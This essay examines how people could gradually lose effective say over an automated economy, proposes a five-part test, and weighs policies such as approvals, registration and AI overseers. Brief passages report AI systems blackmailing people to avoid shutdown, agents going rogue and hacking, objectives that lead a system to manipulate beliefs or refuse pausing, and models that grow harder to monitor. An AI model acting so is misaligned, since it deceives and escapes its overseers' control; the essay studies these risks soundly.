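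Boudry and Friederich argue that for AI systems to grow selfish by natural selection while hiding it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers responding. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this. Ely and Szentes provide one, at least for machines like those in their model. The noise in the reports hides their variants, so the variants don't need to deceive anyone or even know that they are machines.

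The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. In Ely and Szentes's model, people choose which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them, but the software decides how many copies to make. By Boudry and Friederich's test, these machines are at best half domesticated. Which view fits better depends on whether people or machines decide how many copies to make. At present, AI companies decide which models to train and release, so the livestock comparison fits better. It would fit less well if companies let AI agents order and configure the computers for the next generation of agents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

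A paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), thought they had overstated how close ecosystem scenarios were. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against irreversible harm.

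They also argued that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants this but replies that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is a good answer for traits a breeder can see, such as aggression, but a weaker one for traits people can't see or don't think to check. Boudry also supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so even he wouldn't rely on domestication alone.

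An experiment shows how a trait that nobody checks can change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents in a simulated market one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. Each earned 100 units of currency per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market worked.

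In one version of the market, wrong answers cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, agents paid for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote, but wrong answers cost nothing. Their answers became about half as long, and accuracy fell to 10%. Agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, so bad arithmetic spread even though nobody had selected for it. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it makes the rewording itself an unlikely cause of the fall.

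Real customers would soon stop paying for wrong sums, so the experiment is weak evidence that markets in general would behave this way. The experimenters' program, not the agents themselves, also did the copying. But the agents were as domesticated as AI can be, and selection still damaged their accuracy, the quality people would have cared about most.

### Rewarding the helpful systems

Lo and Zhao's model is more hopeful because selection in it can favour AI systems that help people. They consider families of AI systems that share software and computers, so that one failure can hit a whole family at once. Helping people uses up a fraction c of the resources that a system could have spent on copying itself. After a failure, people restore helpful systems with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s. If people give no other reward, the families that grow fastest are those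 in which this share of systems helps people:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/R)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, A is the family's ability to restore itself, and R is people's ability to restore it. A negative result means selection favours no help, and a result above one means every system helps.

Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations and helping people takes 10% of a system's resources. If people never misjudge a system and no family can restore itself, selection favours families in which 20% of the systems help. That share falls to zero if people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time or, even with perfect judgement, once a family can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on how long a generation lasts. But it implies that the power people have while AI systems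 still need them depends on favouring helpful systems when deciding which to restore. If people restore every system alike, the unhelpful ones benefit just as much and multiply faster.

People can do better by rewarding helpful systems all the time instead of only rescuing them after failures. If the extra reward makes up for what systems give up by helping, selection favours families in which every system helps. Paying customers do something close to this for an ordinary firm, and this is the strongest reason to expect competition to work. It requires customers who have something to offer and can tell which systems deserve it.

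Checking which AI systems are helpful takes effort. If a few people do it carefully, everyone benefits from the better systems, even people who never check. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who don't check then do better than those who do, so checking can die out. Even if checking brings some private benefit, enough people have to do it at the start. Otherwise AI systems have little reason to help, which makes checking even less worthwhile.

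## When would people lose effective say?

People have effective say over an economic decision when they can find out about it, change it, and make the change last without sacrificing more than they can bear. They can do this through their work, their spending (which can reward helpful AI systems), what they own, and the state.

### The four levers

Work gives people influence because firms need workers, who can strike or refuse to join an industry they object to. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century. But a strike loses its force if the employer can immediately hand the work to AI systems. Workers' influence may weaken even before then, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect machines to acquire. Pay would be a poor warning sign of this loss. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues,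 wages rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Household spending, which made up about 70% of American GDP up to 2024, steers what firms make, but much of it depends on wages. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and sells $70 of the output to households. At least $10 of household spending then comes from other sources, such as dividends and pensions. If wages fall to $10 and households still buy $70 of output, at least $60 has to come from those other sources. People's power as customers would then depend mostly on what they owned and what the state paid them.

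Ownership gives shareholders less say when they can't judge what their AI systems do, because their authority is then only formal. It may also not give people a say if new wealth comes from things they don't own. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of the English aristocracy in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Modern investors can move money into new industries more easily than landowners could, but only into companies that accept outside investors.

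The state taxes, regulates and enforces contracts. The other levers partly depend on it, since a share certificate is worth little if no court will uphold it. The state in turn needs people to pay taxes, obey most laws without being forced to, and serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could weaken this dependence on people if AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the policing.

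Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual example. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that governments that live on AI revenue would lose their reason to look after citizens, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments use oil money to provide citizens with jobs, services and subsidies. The comparison better supports Kulveit and colleagues' narrower point that such governments can act more independently of their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a government's revenue doesn't by itself determine how much say citizens have.

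### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. It is easy to overlook the second influence because nobody has seen an economy without it.
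3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively. A media company that profits from attention, for example, could use AI to make its content more addictive.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

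The argument doesn't need a machine revolt, since each system could do what its user asked while the overall result got worse for people.

The historical evidence best supports the claim that rulers treat people better when they need or fear them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Carvalho writes that advanced economies built welfare states after industrialisation to stave off socialist revolution. But these cases can't show what a rich state would do if it needed nobody. Families and governments already support many people who can't work, because others care about them or expect to need the same help. This support could continue in an automated economy if the people who care still control enough resources to provide it.

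Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay well off, and may even get richer, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is producing more than ever.

A household's income can grow for years before the household becomes unable to afford a home. Suppose its income is $100,000 and grows by 5% a year, while its rent is $10,000 and grows by 20% a year because machines compete for the same land. After 18 years, its income would be about $241,000 and its rent about $266,000. Duvenaud expects something like this sequence, with a long comfortable period before land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce. A household that owned its land would avoid the rent, as long as the courts protected its title and land taxes stayed low.

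### How the economy, state and culture affect each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would make people depend on officials instead of employers. Voters could elect a government to do this if the economy stopped serving them, but a government that distributed most people's income would have a great deal of power over them.

Companies would also try to influence the government. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could do the same with far more money, and with systems that wrote much of what people read. If voters came to believe that handing decisions to AI was sensible and modern, their representatives would have little reason to stop it.

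The economy, state and culture can also influence one another in ways that help people. A government that still answers to voters can break up a company, and a public that distrusts AI can refuse its products. In Carvalho's account of the welfare state, politics corrected an economy that was making many people's lives worse. That correction worked because workers could still threaten the people in power. Whether these three correct one another or fail together depends on how much leverage people still have when problems begin.

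### A test for effective say

A government could keep every legal power it has today and still be unable to change what AI systems do. To have effective say over a decision, people need to be able to:

- notice it
- understand it
- forbid it
- enforce the ban
- survive the disruption that follows

They lose effective say over that decision if any one of these five fails. If a government had an independent 90% chance of managing each one, it would manage all five about 59% of the time.

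Suppose AI systems run a country's electricity grid and food distribution. They gradually shift power from cold stores in small towns to data centres, which pay more, and the food supply to those towns gets worse. The government wants to reverse this.

People have to notice a change before they can respond to it. If the power supply to cold stores falls by 0.1% a week, nobody will see it in the weekly figures, but the loss reaches 5% after a year and 23% after five. A statistics office with its own meters would easily find the decline, but one that relied on summaries from the system that runs the grid might miss it.

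Officials then have to understand why the electricity is moving and what would happen if they moved it back. In its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, 80,000 Hours describes officials who find they don't understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. They would probably ask another AI system for advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-launch check that no single answer can do much harm would miss this, because the user's trust grows with each answer. Officials who always accepted the adviser's account would keep only formal authority over the grid.

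Forbidding the change may be the easiest part. Parliament needs only a majority and a short law, though companies that profit from the data centres will lobby against it. Outsiders can also see this part most clearly, so someone who studied only the country's laws might conclude that people were firmly in control.

To enforce the law, inspectors must check that the power reaches the cold stores, and the state must be able to punish the operator or take over its equipment. This is harder if the operator is a foreign company. Carvalho warns that leading AI companies could mount the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to critical software. Trying to enforce the law could then cause the disruption that the country has to survive.

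Suppose the company does withdraw its systems, and the government needs 90 days to train enough people to restore normal food deliveries. Shops and warehouses hold enough food for ten days of normal eating. Until the new staff are ready, these stocks have to cover the difference between what people eat and what existing staff can deliver without AI.

| Situation | Deliveries without AI, as a share of normal eating | Eating, as a share of normal | How long stocks last |
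|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after AI systems take over | 90% | 100% | 100 days |
| Ten years later | 60% | 100% | 25 days |
| Ten years later, with rationing | 60% | 70% | 100 days |

Suppose a government can at first remove the AI systems that run its economy and still keep everyone fed. Ten years later, it can't do so without severe rationing, because experienced staff have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The law hasn't changed, and the AI systems have obeyed every order. Whether people still have effective say depends partly on whether they would accept eating 30% less for three months, and a government facing an election might not risk asking them to.

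*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a related scenario. AI systems that manage energy cause longer and longer blackouts, and countries remove AI from critical infrastructure, after which public services get worse and unrest grows. Leaving 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States unmet for three months would cost an estimated $2.26 trillion, the midpoint of the range. That is roughly 5% of what the two economies produce in a year, comparable to a bad recession. The estimate covers only the electricity shortage, and an average cost doesn't show how severe the effects would be at a hospital or water plant without power.

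People who fail the test may still be able to regain their say. If the government in the example trained staff fast enough to raise deliveries without AI by five percentage points a year, it would return to 90% in six years. The loss becomes permanent when people can no longer carry out such a programme, for instance because the companies that run the food system can always get it cancelled.

### The point of no return

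The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, uses the term "point of no return" for the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He adds that people will probably lose this influence gradually over an extended period, rather than in a single day.

His main argument is that this could happen before economic growth speeds up. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still hold the real power in a political faction. If its safeguards were defective, it could support the officials who already believed the safeguards worked, and it might not need to defeat an army.

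Kokotajlo also points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. This shows that power can shift long before output does. It is weaker evidence about AI, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. He calls his arguments inconclusive, though in a later review he stood by them and wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated.

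The point of no return and the loss of effective say can come at different times. A government might still be able to redirect the grid after a developer has trained a dangerous system that nobody will manage to stop. It might also lose control of the grid for six years and then regain it, without passing a point of no return.

In a sudden seizure of power, AI systems or the people who control them would stop obeying, perhaps by locking operators out of the grid, and everyone affected would soon know. In a gradual loss, the systems may never refuse an order, but officials stop giving orders that they expect to end in disaster. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Krook's prediction of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that leads to a tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh for the idea that slowly accumulating damage could end in sudden collapse.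 In the food example, a flood that knocked out the AI systems in the tenth year could be enough to cause such a collapse.

Gradually losing effective say also makes it easier for AI to seize control, since a system that already runs the grid has less left to take over. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one where people get partway into gradual disempowerment and then lose control through badly designed AI or a faster takeover.

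### Who expects what

Duvenaud, who is among the most pessimistic, gives a 70 to 80% probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, and he expects AI to end that protection. Unemployed people would have to campaign for a larger share of government payments, and if the total were fixed, each group could gain only at another's expense. Perhaps 30 or 40% of people would be free to protest all day. Governments would be tempted to restrict protest, and would no longer need those people to move around freely for work. He concedes that people might persuade the government to increase the total, and that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small income from the machine economy forever.

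He compares people's future position to that of kings who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. But English kings lost some of their power through violence. Parliament's forces defeated Charles I in a war and executed him, and James II fled after an invasion. Later monarchs gave up most of what remained peacefully, but the comparison fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual loss.

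Robin Hanson expects property and law to protect people better than this. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world where robots do nearly all the work and people live on shares, patents and land. The economy might double every month, and the value of these assets would grow about as fast. At that rate, $10,000 in assets would grow to about $41 million in a year. Hanson accepts that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

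Hanson also discusses a world run by computer copies of human brains. These copies could easily buy the rest of the Earth but wouldn't care enough to do so, and he hopes they would leave people in peace, just as workers today rarely kill retired people and take their property. Workers have good reasons not to, because their parents are among the retired and they hope to retire themselves. The brain copies would share some of those reasons, since they would also retire, by running at slower speeds, and would want the same protection. An ordinary AI system has no parents to protect and may never retire, so the comparison is much weaker for the AI that companies are now building.

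Hanson and Duvenaud disagree less about how much control people would keep than about what would happen if they lost it. Hanson writes that robots would make most concrete decisions, while people might still choose some high-level policies. The comfortable retirees he describes would fail most parts of the test for effective say, and their comfort would depend on machines continuing to follow the law.

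Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will get into this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to adapt to a major new technology, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI. If they are right, the government in the food example has plenty of time to train staff and build up stocks. But the loss in that example was already slow, with ten years between the first two rows of the table. Slow change helps only if people use the time to prepare, and a company that saves money by letting its experts retire has little reason to train replacements.

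Carvalho worries more about the people who control AI than about the AI itself, and asks who will control them. If a small elite no longer needed workers, soldiers or taxpayers, it could abandon public education and would have no reason to support a guaranteed income. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, an anonymous expert describes a milder case in which so many people hand decisions to AI tools from two companies that the owners gain influence.

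One way to tell these possibilities apart is to ask whether the elite could pass the test. If the head of an AI company can redirect the grid and the government can't, a person holds the power and the economy isn't autonomous. Most people would have lost their say in either case. The head of the company might not keep that power, because he would also depend on systems that knew more than he did.

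### Measuring lost influence

Researchers have begun to measure small parts of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or decisions that depended on personal values. In some, people asked for romantic messages, received them with advice on how many hours to wait before replying, and appeared to send them word for word. A few later regretted sending them, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

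Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who submitted ratings could explain it. Users also rated these conversations above average, so a company that trains AI on users' approval may be teaching it to take decisions away from them.

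The study measures influence over individuals, so it can't show who controls a grid or a company. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out most loss of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation doesn't count as disempowered. That makes sense for one traveller but not for a whole country, which may need the old skill when the new system fails, as the food example shows.

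*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops formal measures of people's power to achieve their goals, which an AI system could try to increase. The resulting incentives were mostly desirable, but they could also lead the system to manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. It could therefore increase people's measured power while becoming harder to overrule. The paper doesn't examine people's power to influence one another, which is central to politics.

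Other figures track how far AI has spread. *The Agentic Economy* lists $252.3 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024 and official statistics showing that 20% of firms use AI, and argues that no single indicator can describe the change. These figures don't measure how much control people keep. A firm that uses AI for a single decision that nobody there can reverse can have less control over it than a firm that uses AI in every department.

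Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of whether people still have effective say. Governments could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. That measure would be noisy, since people wrote tax codes that were hard to understand long before AI.

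Many claims about this still rest on opinion. One expert in the survey of 272 cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for keeping their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10% under current practices and 5% with practical, low-cost controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale of human influence from zero to one, but a single number wouldn't show whether everyone had some influence or a few people had all of it.

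The test for effective say suggests which indicators would give the most useful warning.

| What people need to do | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spending by AI systems that no person reviews | It grows faster than independent auditing |
| Understand | Share of deliberately flawed proposals that human reviewers reject | It falls as proposals become longer or more frequent |
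| Forbid | Share of government revenue that comes from AI companies | It rises while revenue from people's work shrinks |
| Enforce | Time that AI operators take to carry out official orders | It lengthens, or operators win exemptions |
| Survive | How long essential services can run without AI | It becomes shorter than the time needed to restore human control |

GDP, wages and the number of laws about AI would be much less useful, because all three could rise while people's influence fell.

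The ability to survive without AI is probably the easiest to test. Food distributors could run one region without AI for a week each year and publish how much they delivered. In the example, that figure would have dropped by about three percentage points a year. Within the first year, stocks would have stopped covering normal eating for the 90 days of retraining. Rationing to 70% would have stopped being enough about ten years later. The drills would have shown the government the early loss and how much time it had left to act.

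## Could people keep the last word, and should they?

If a government's drills showed that it was losing the ability to feed people without AI, it would have to train more staff and also choose which economic decisions to keep in human hands. Researchers, lawyers and AI companies have proposed several ways to keep people in control, but a few of these would protect people's income while doing almost nothing to protect their say in economic decisions.

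The key question in each case is whether people have delegated a decision or given it away. They have delegated it if they can still change the instructions, switch to another system or decide for themselves, without sacrificing more than they would be willing to.

### Approving large investments and new companies

A law could require a panel of people to approve any investment of more than, say, $100 million by an AI-run company. AI systems would still set prices and order supplies, but people would decide which power stations, mines and factories were built. Merger law already works somewhat like this. American companies must report large mergers in advance and usually wait 30 days, so that officials can object.

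If companies proposed 2,000 such investments a year and each one took four reviewers six weeks, the work would occupy about 1,000 people, so salaries wouldn't be a problem. Delay and evasion could matter more. A company could split a $1 billion data centre into eleven projects of about $91 million each, so the panel would have to work out which projects belonged together. If its members couldn't judge the plans, they would have only formal authority.

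Delaware may soon test a system in which state officials approve companies that an AI then manages. A draft law there would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent would run without any directors, executives or employees. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, the company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The person or company funding it would have limited liability, except in cases such as fraud. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could join a trial, and those companies would need a minimum amount of capital and have to tell business partners that they were autonomous. Critics call the idea a "solution in search of a problem". The legislature returns in January 2027.

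The committee would control entry, but the AI manager would make the ordinary business decisions afterwards. The expiry date may be the better safeguard. The law would lapse 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it, so people could withdraw the permission by doing nothing. That works only if the state can still do without the companies by then. If they were delivering half the state's food, legislators would probably extend the law.

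### Registration and liability

Registering every agent to a responsible person would let people decide which agents may do business. A registrar could strike off an agent that defrauded its customers, and banks could refuse to deal with unregistered ones. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper against legal personhood for AI, also calls for a natural person to control each system and for courts to be able to read a record of its decisions. Keeping such records would cost money and might slow agents down, and a system could record a respectable but false reason for what it did. A register in one country also wouldn't cover agents running in another.

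Liability leaves the decision with the company and makes it pay for the harm. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), the legal scholar Claudio Zucca explains how this could fail. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread risky work over many of them and keep little money in each. Suppose an owner has $10 million and runs 100 delivery routes. If one company holds all the money and runs every route, someone who suffers $1 million of damage can recover all of it. If the owner splits the money and routes equally among 100 companies, the same person can recover only $100,000. A rule requiring every company to have at least $100,000 would allow both arrangements.

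The companies may also share an AI model. If one defect caused an accident on every route in the same week, the damage would be $100 million and the companies together would have $10 million. An insurer that had planned for one accident a year could go bankrupt too. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive is the decisive one, and that under current rules developers pay for only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. Making them pay for more would make AI more expensive and might drive out smaller developers. Even then, a company that could afford the damages could keep doing what people objected to.

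### Markets behind a wall

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, classifies agent markets by whether people designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how easily money and goods cross into the human economy. In a deliberately walled-off market, people would control what crosses between the two. For example, agents might pay one another in tokens for data and computing time, while a public body decided how many tokens could be exchanged for dollars.

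Suppose agents hold tokens worth $1 billion and can convert 2% of them a week. If a pricing error cut the tokens' value by 90% overnight, the money reaching the human economy that week would fall by $18 million, not $900 million, and officials could suspend conversion while they investigated. The limit would also slow useful trade between the agent and human economies.

A wall suits software far better than mines and factories, though, because an AI system that makes aluminium uses the same land and electricity as everyone else. Software can also escape. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions hundreds of OpenAI's test agents that went rogue and took part in hacking in July. Even if the wall were technically perfect, some people outside it would make money from the trade and want a higher limit.

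### AI overseers

People can read only a small fraction of what AI agents do, so most of these measures would need other AI systems to watch the agents and report to people, who would decide what to do. The cost depends on how many different overseers people want. If one overseer misses 10% of violations, adding a second with the same miss rate but independent mistakes would cut that to 1%, while adding a copy of the first would catch nothing new.

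Hadfield and Koh cite work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen on using AI systems' imperfect memory to screen for bad ones. A system that can't remember earlier tests may be unable to tell a test from a real case, which gives it a reason to behave well in both. That could help people choose trustworthy AI overseers. But the chapter also cites Anthropic's finding that one of its models tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. An overseer would know a great deal about the people it reported to, and could use that knowledge against them. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Even an overseer that worked perfectly could make no difference if officials had no power to act on its reports.

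### Property for people only

Banning AI systems from owning property would keep an owner's choices with people, including what to build on a piece of land and whether to sell it. To work, the ban would also have to cover companies. Every firm would need a person who could dismiss its AI manager and who wasn't merely following the manager's instructions, and officials would find the second condition very hard to check. The ban would also give up the chance to hold AI systems accountable through property of their own.

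Hoel and Aguirre oppose machine-only corporations because they think granting AI almost any right would lead to more rights, and eventually to a "rights monster" that disempowers people. The history they cite is some evidence against this. They trace the idea of an artificial legal person to a commentary by Pope Innocent IV in 1250, which explained how a monastery could have certain rights. Nearly 800 years later, companies can own land but can't vote in elections, so the law can grant some rights without granting them all. This precedent may be weaker for AI corporations, which, unlike monasteries, could copy themselves many times and run without people.

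With a public wealth fund, a government would acquire shares in companies and pay everyone a dividend. If AI-run companies earned $20 trillion a year and the fund owned 30% of them, it could pay 300 million citizens $20,000 each. The government would first have to buy the shares, which would be enormously expensive, or make companies issue new ones, which existing owners would fight. People would keep a claim on the profits, but the fund's managers would cast the shareholder votes.

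Giving shares directly to citizens would give them the votes as well, as long as they kept the shares. Russia distributed privatisation vouchers to its citizens in 1992, and many people sold theirs cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent that, but then a family in an emergency couldn't raise money from its shares.

A dividend also lasts only as long as the people who pay it want to, or have to. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's funding, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote, and the next governor campaigned on restoring the full payment.

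### Korinek's three options

In his 2018 slides, Korinek set out three long-run policies to stop machines from crowding people off land and other scarce resources.

The first is a subsistence income, a regular payment that covers what people need to live. In the simple version of Korinek's model used earlier, 300 units of land can support 1,200 machines and no people. Supporting 100 people as well would leave room for about 1,020 machines. He notes that technology may reduce the income people need. If it halved that amount, there would be room for about 1,125 machines.

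The second is a "human reservation", meaning restricted property rights for people. Suppose 100 units of land were reserved for 100 people, who worked them without machines. The land would barely support them, and the other 200 units would support 800 machines. Keeping the same 100 people alive this way means 400 fewer machines, compared with about 180 fewer if they received an income. In return, they wouldn't rely on payments that someone could stop. They could live better by renting the land out, but then they would depend on their tenants.

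Korinek's third policy is to steer technological progress. A government could favour machines that need less land, or tools that make people more productive. It could also limit how capable AI becomes. OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may be relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard limits on computing power. An income or a reservation protects people from machines that can outcompete them, while steering might prevent anyone from building such machines. But people could lose very large benefits, since the same systems might have cured diseases.

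Steering also needs governments to think years ahead, but in *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects much AI policy to take shape amid overlapping emergencies, such as the rush to fix the critical software flaws that AI systems found in October. Ball works at OpenAI, but the essay gives his own views, not the company's.

### Income and say

| Measure | Effect on people's income | Effect on people's say |
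|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Indirect | Strong, if reviewers understand the plans |
| Registration | None | People can remove an agent |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Weak |
| Walled-off markets | Limits losses | Covers only what crosses the wall |
| AI overseers | None | People notice more, but need other powers to act |
| Bar on AI ownership | Helps people who own property | Strong, if owners can dismiss AI managers |
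| Public fund | Strong | Weak, unless citizens control the votes |
| Subsistence income | Strong | None |
| Limits on AI capability | May preserve some wages | Strong, if AI stays simple enough to check |

A country could adopt everything in the table that scores well on income and still fail the five-part test for effective say. Conversely, a government that kept every veto but let most people fall into poverty might find that nobody could withstand the disruption of using one, since a household that needs Friday's payment can withstand much less than one with three months' savings.

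### The competition problem

Human approval takes time, and a company or country that skips it may get ahead. Suppose two countries have automated economies that could double every year, but one requires approvals that add three months to each doubling. After ten years, its economy is 256 times its original size, while the other country's is 1,024 times. If economies doubled only every 25 years, much as the world economy does now, the same delay would leave the cautious country less than 1% behind after ten years. The problem therefore becomes serious only if growth is extremely fast, which is also when people would most want the approvals.

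Reviewers could shorten the delay by studying the next plans while builders finished the current ones, and they might catch some expensive mistakes. But a government that expected its rival to become four times as large, with a proportionally larger army, would be tempted to drop the requirement.

Whether a country should drop human approval to keep up with a rival depends on what it would gain. If doing so puts AI systems in charge, the country's people lose what they were competing to protect. A government that believes this will keep human approval as long as its rival does, so it mainly needs proof that the rival is complying. But a government that expects its own AI systems to stay loyal has a reason to cheat even when the rival complies, so an agreement with it also needs penalties.

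Beliefs about the other side can decide the outcome. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball told a Harvard audience that people in the AI industry silently agree that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said they agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Two governments that shared this intuition would drop their safeguards even if both preferred to keep them.

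Within one country, a law that binds every company removes most of the disadvantage. If a company gains $50 million a year by skipping approval and inspectors catch one offender in five each year, the fine has to exceed $250 million to deter it. Many thinly funded companies couldn't pay that, so the government might have to take away their licences or cut off their electricity instead.

A group of countries could refuse goods from companies that operate without human approval, much as they refuse unsafe food. A company outside the group that cut its costs by 5% by dropping human approval but lost 40% of its customers would be worse off. Such a ban wouldn't deter machine firms that sold only to one another, and it wouldn't stop an army. Restraining them would require controlling things the machines can't yet make for themselves, such as advanced chips.

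Any agreement would also need something to inspect, and a human signature on a plan doesn't prove that a human decided anything. Data centres are easier to find and count, which favours Aguirre's limits on computing power. OpenAI would base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own figures as a start. It wants shared standards because caution puts a developer at a disadvantage if it acts alone, and it describes its pause in training in September as having "a real competitive cost". OpenAI is arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, but the problem it describes is real.

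Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for governments to prohibit the technology. A ban would be simpler to judge than thousands of separate approvals, though each country would still have to trust that the others weren't building in secret. The article also reports that the American government's use of export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. If so, a state could still overrule a leading AI company in 2026, at least one on its own territory.

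### The case against giving up control

A public argument about whether people should keep control began in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he called it absurd to attribute such a view to him.

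Amodei's argument would hold even if AI made good decisions. He doubts the claim, which defenders of autocracy have made for thousands of years, that autocracy produces better and faster decisions than democracy. But even if it were true, he says, people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and he applies the same reasoning to government by AI. He has mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he treats as a separate question.

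Castro (2026) remarks in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate these two questions. They are hard to separate in an economy because routine decisions accumulate. An AI system that decides which factory gets electricity this afternoon is doing a task, but if it decides this every afternoon for twenty years, it determines which towns still have factories. By the test of reversibility, this is still delegation if people could run the grid another way next year. If they couldn't, the AI system has come to govern without anyone voting for it.

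Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. This criticism is fair to all the leading companies. The objection also fits the reversibility test, because people can more easily refuse a system before their food supply depends on it.

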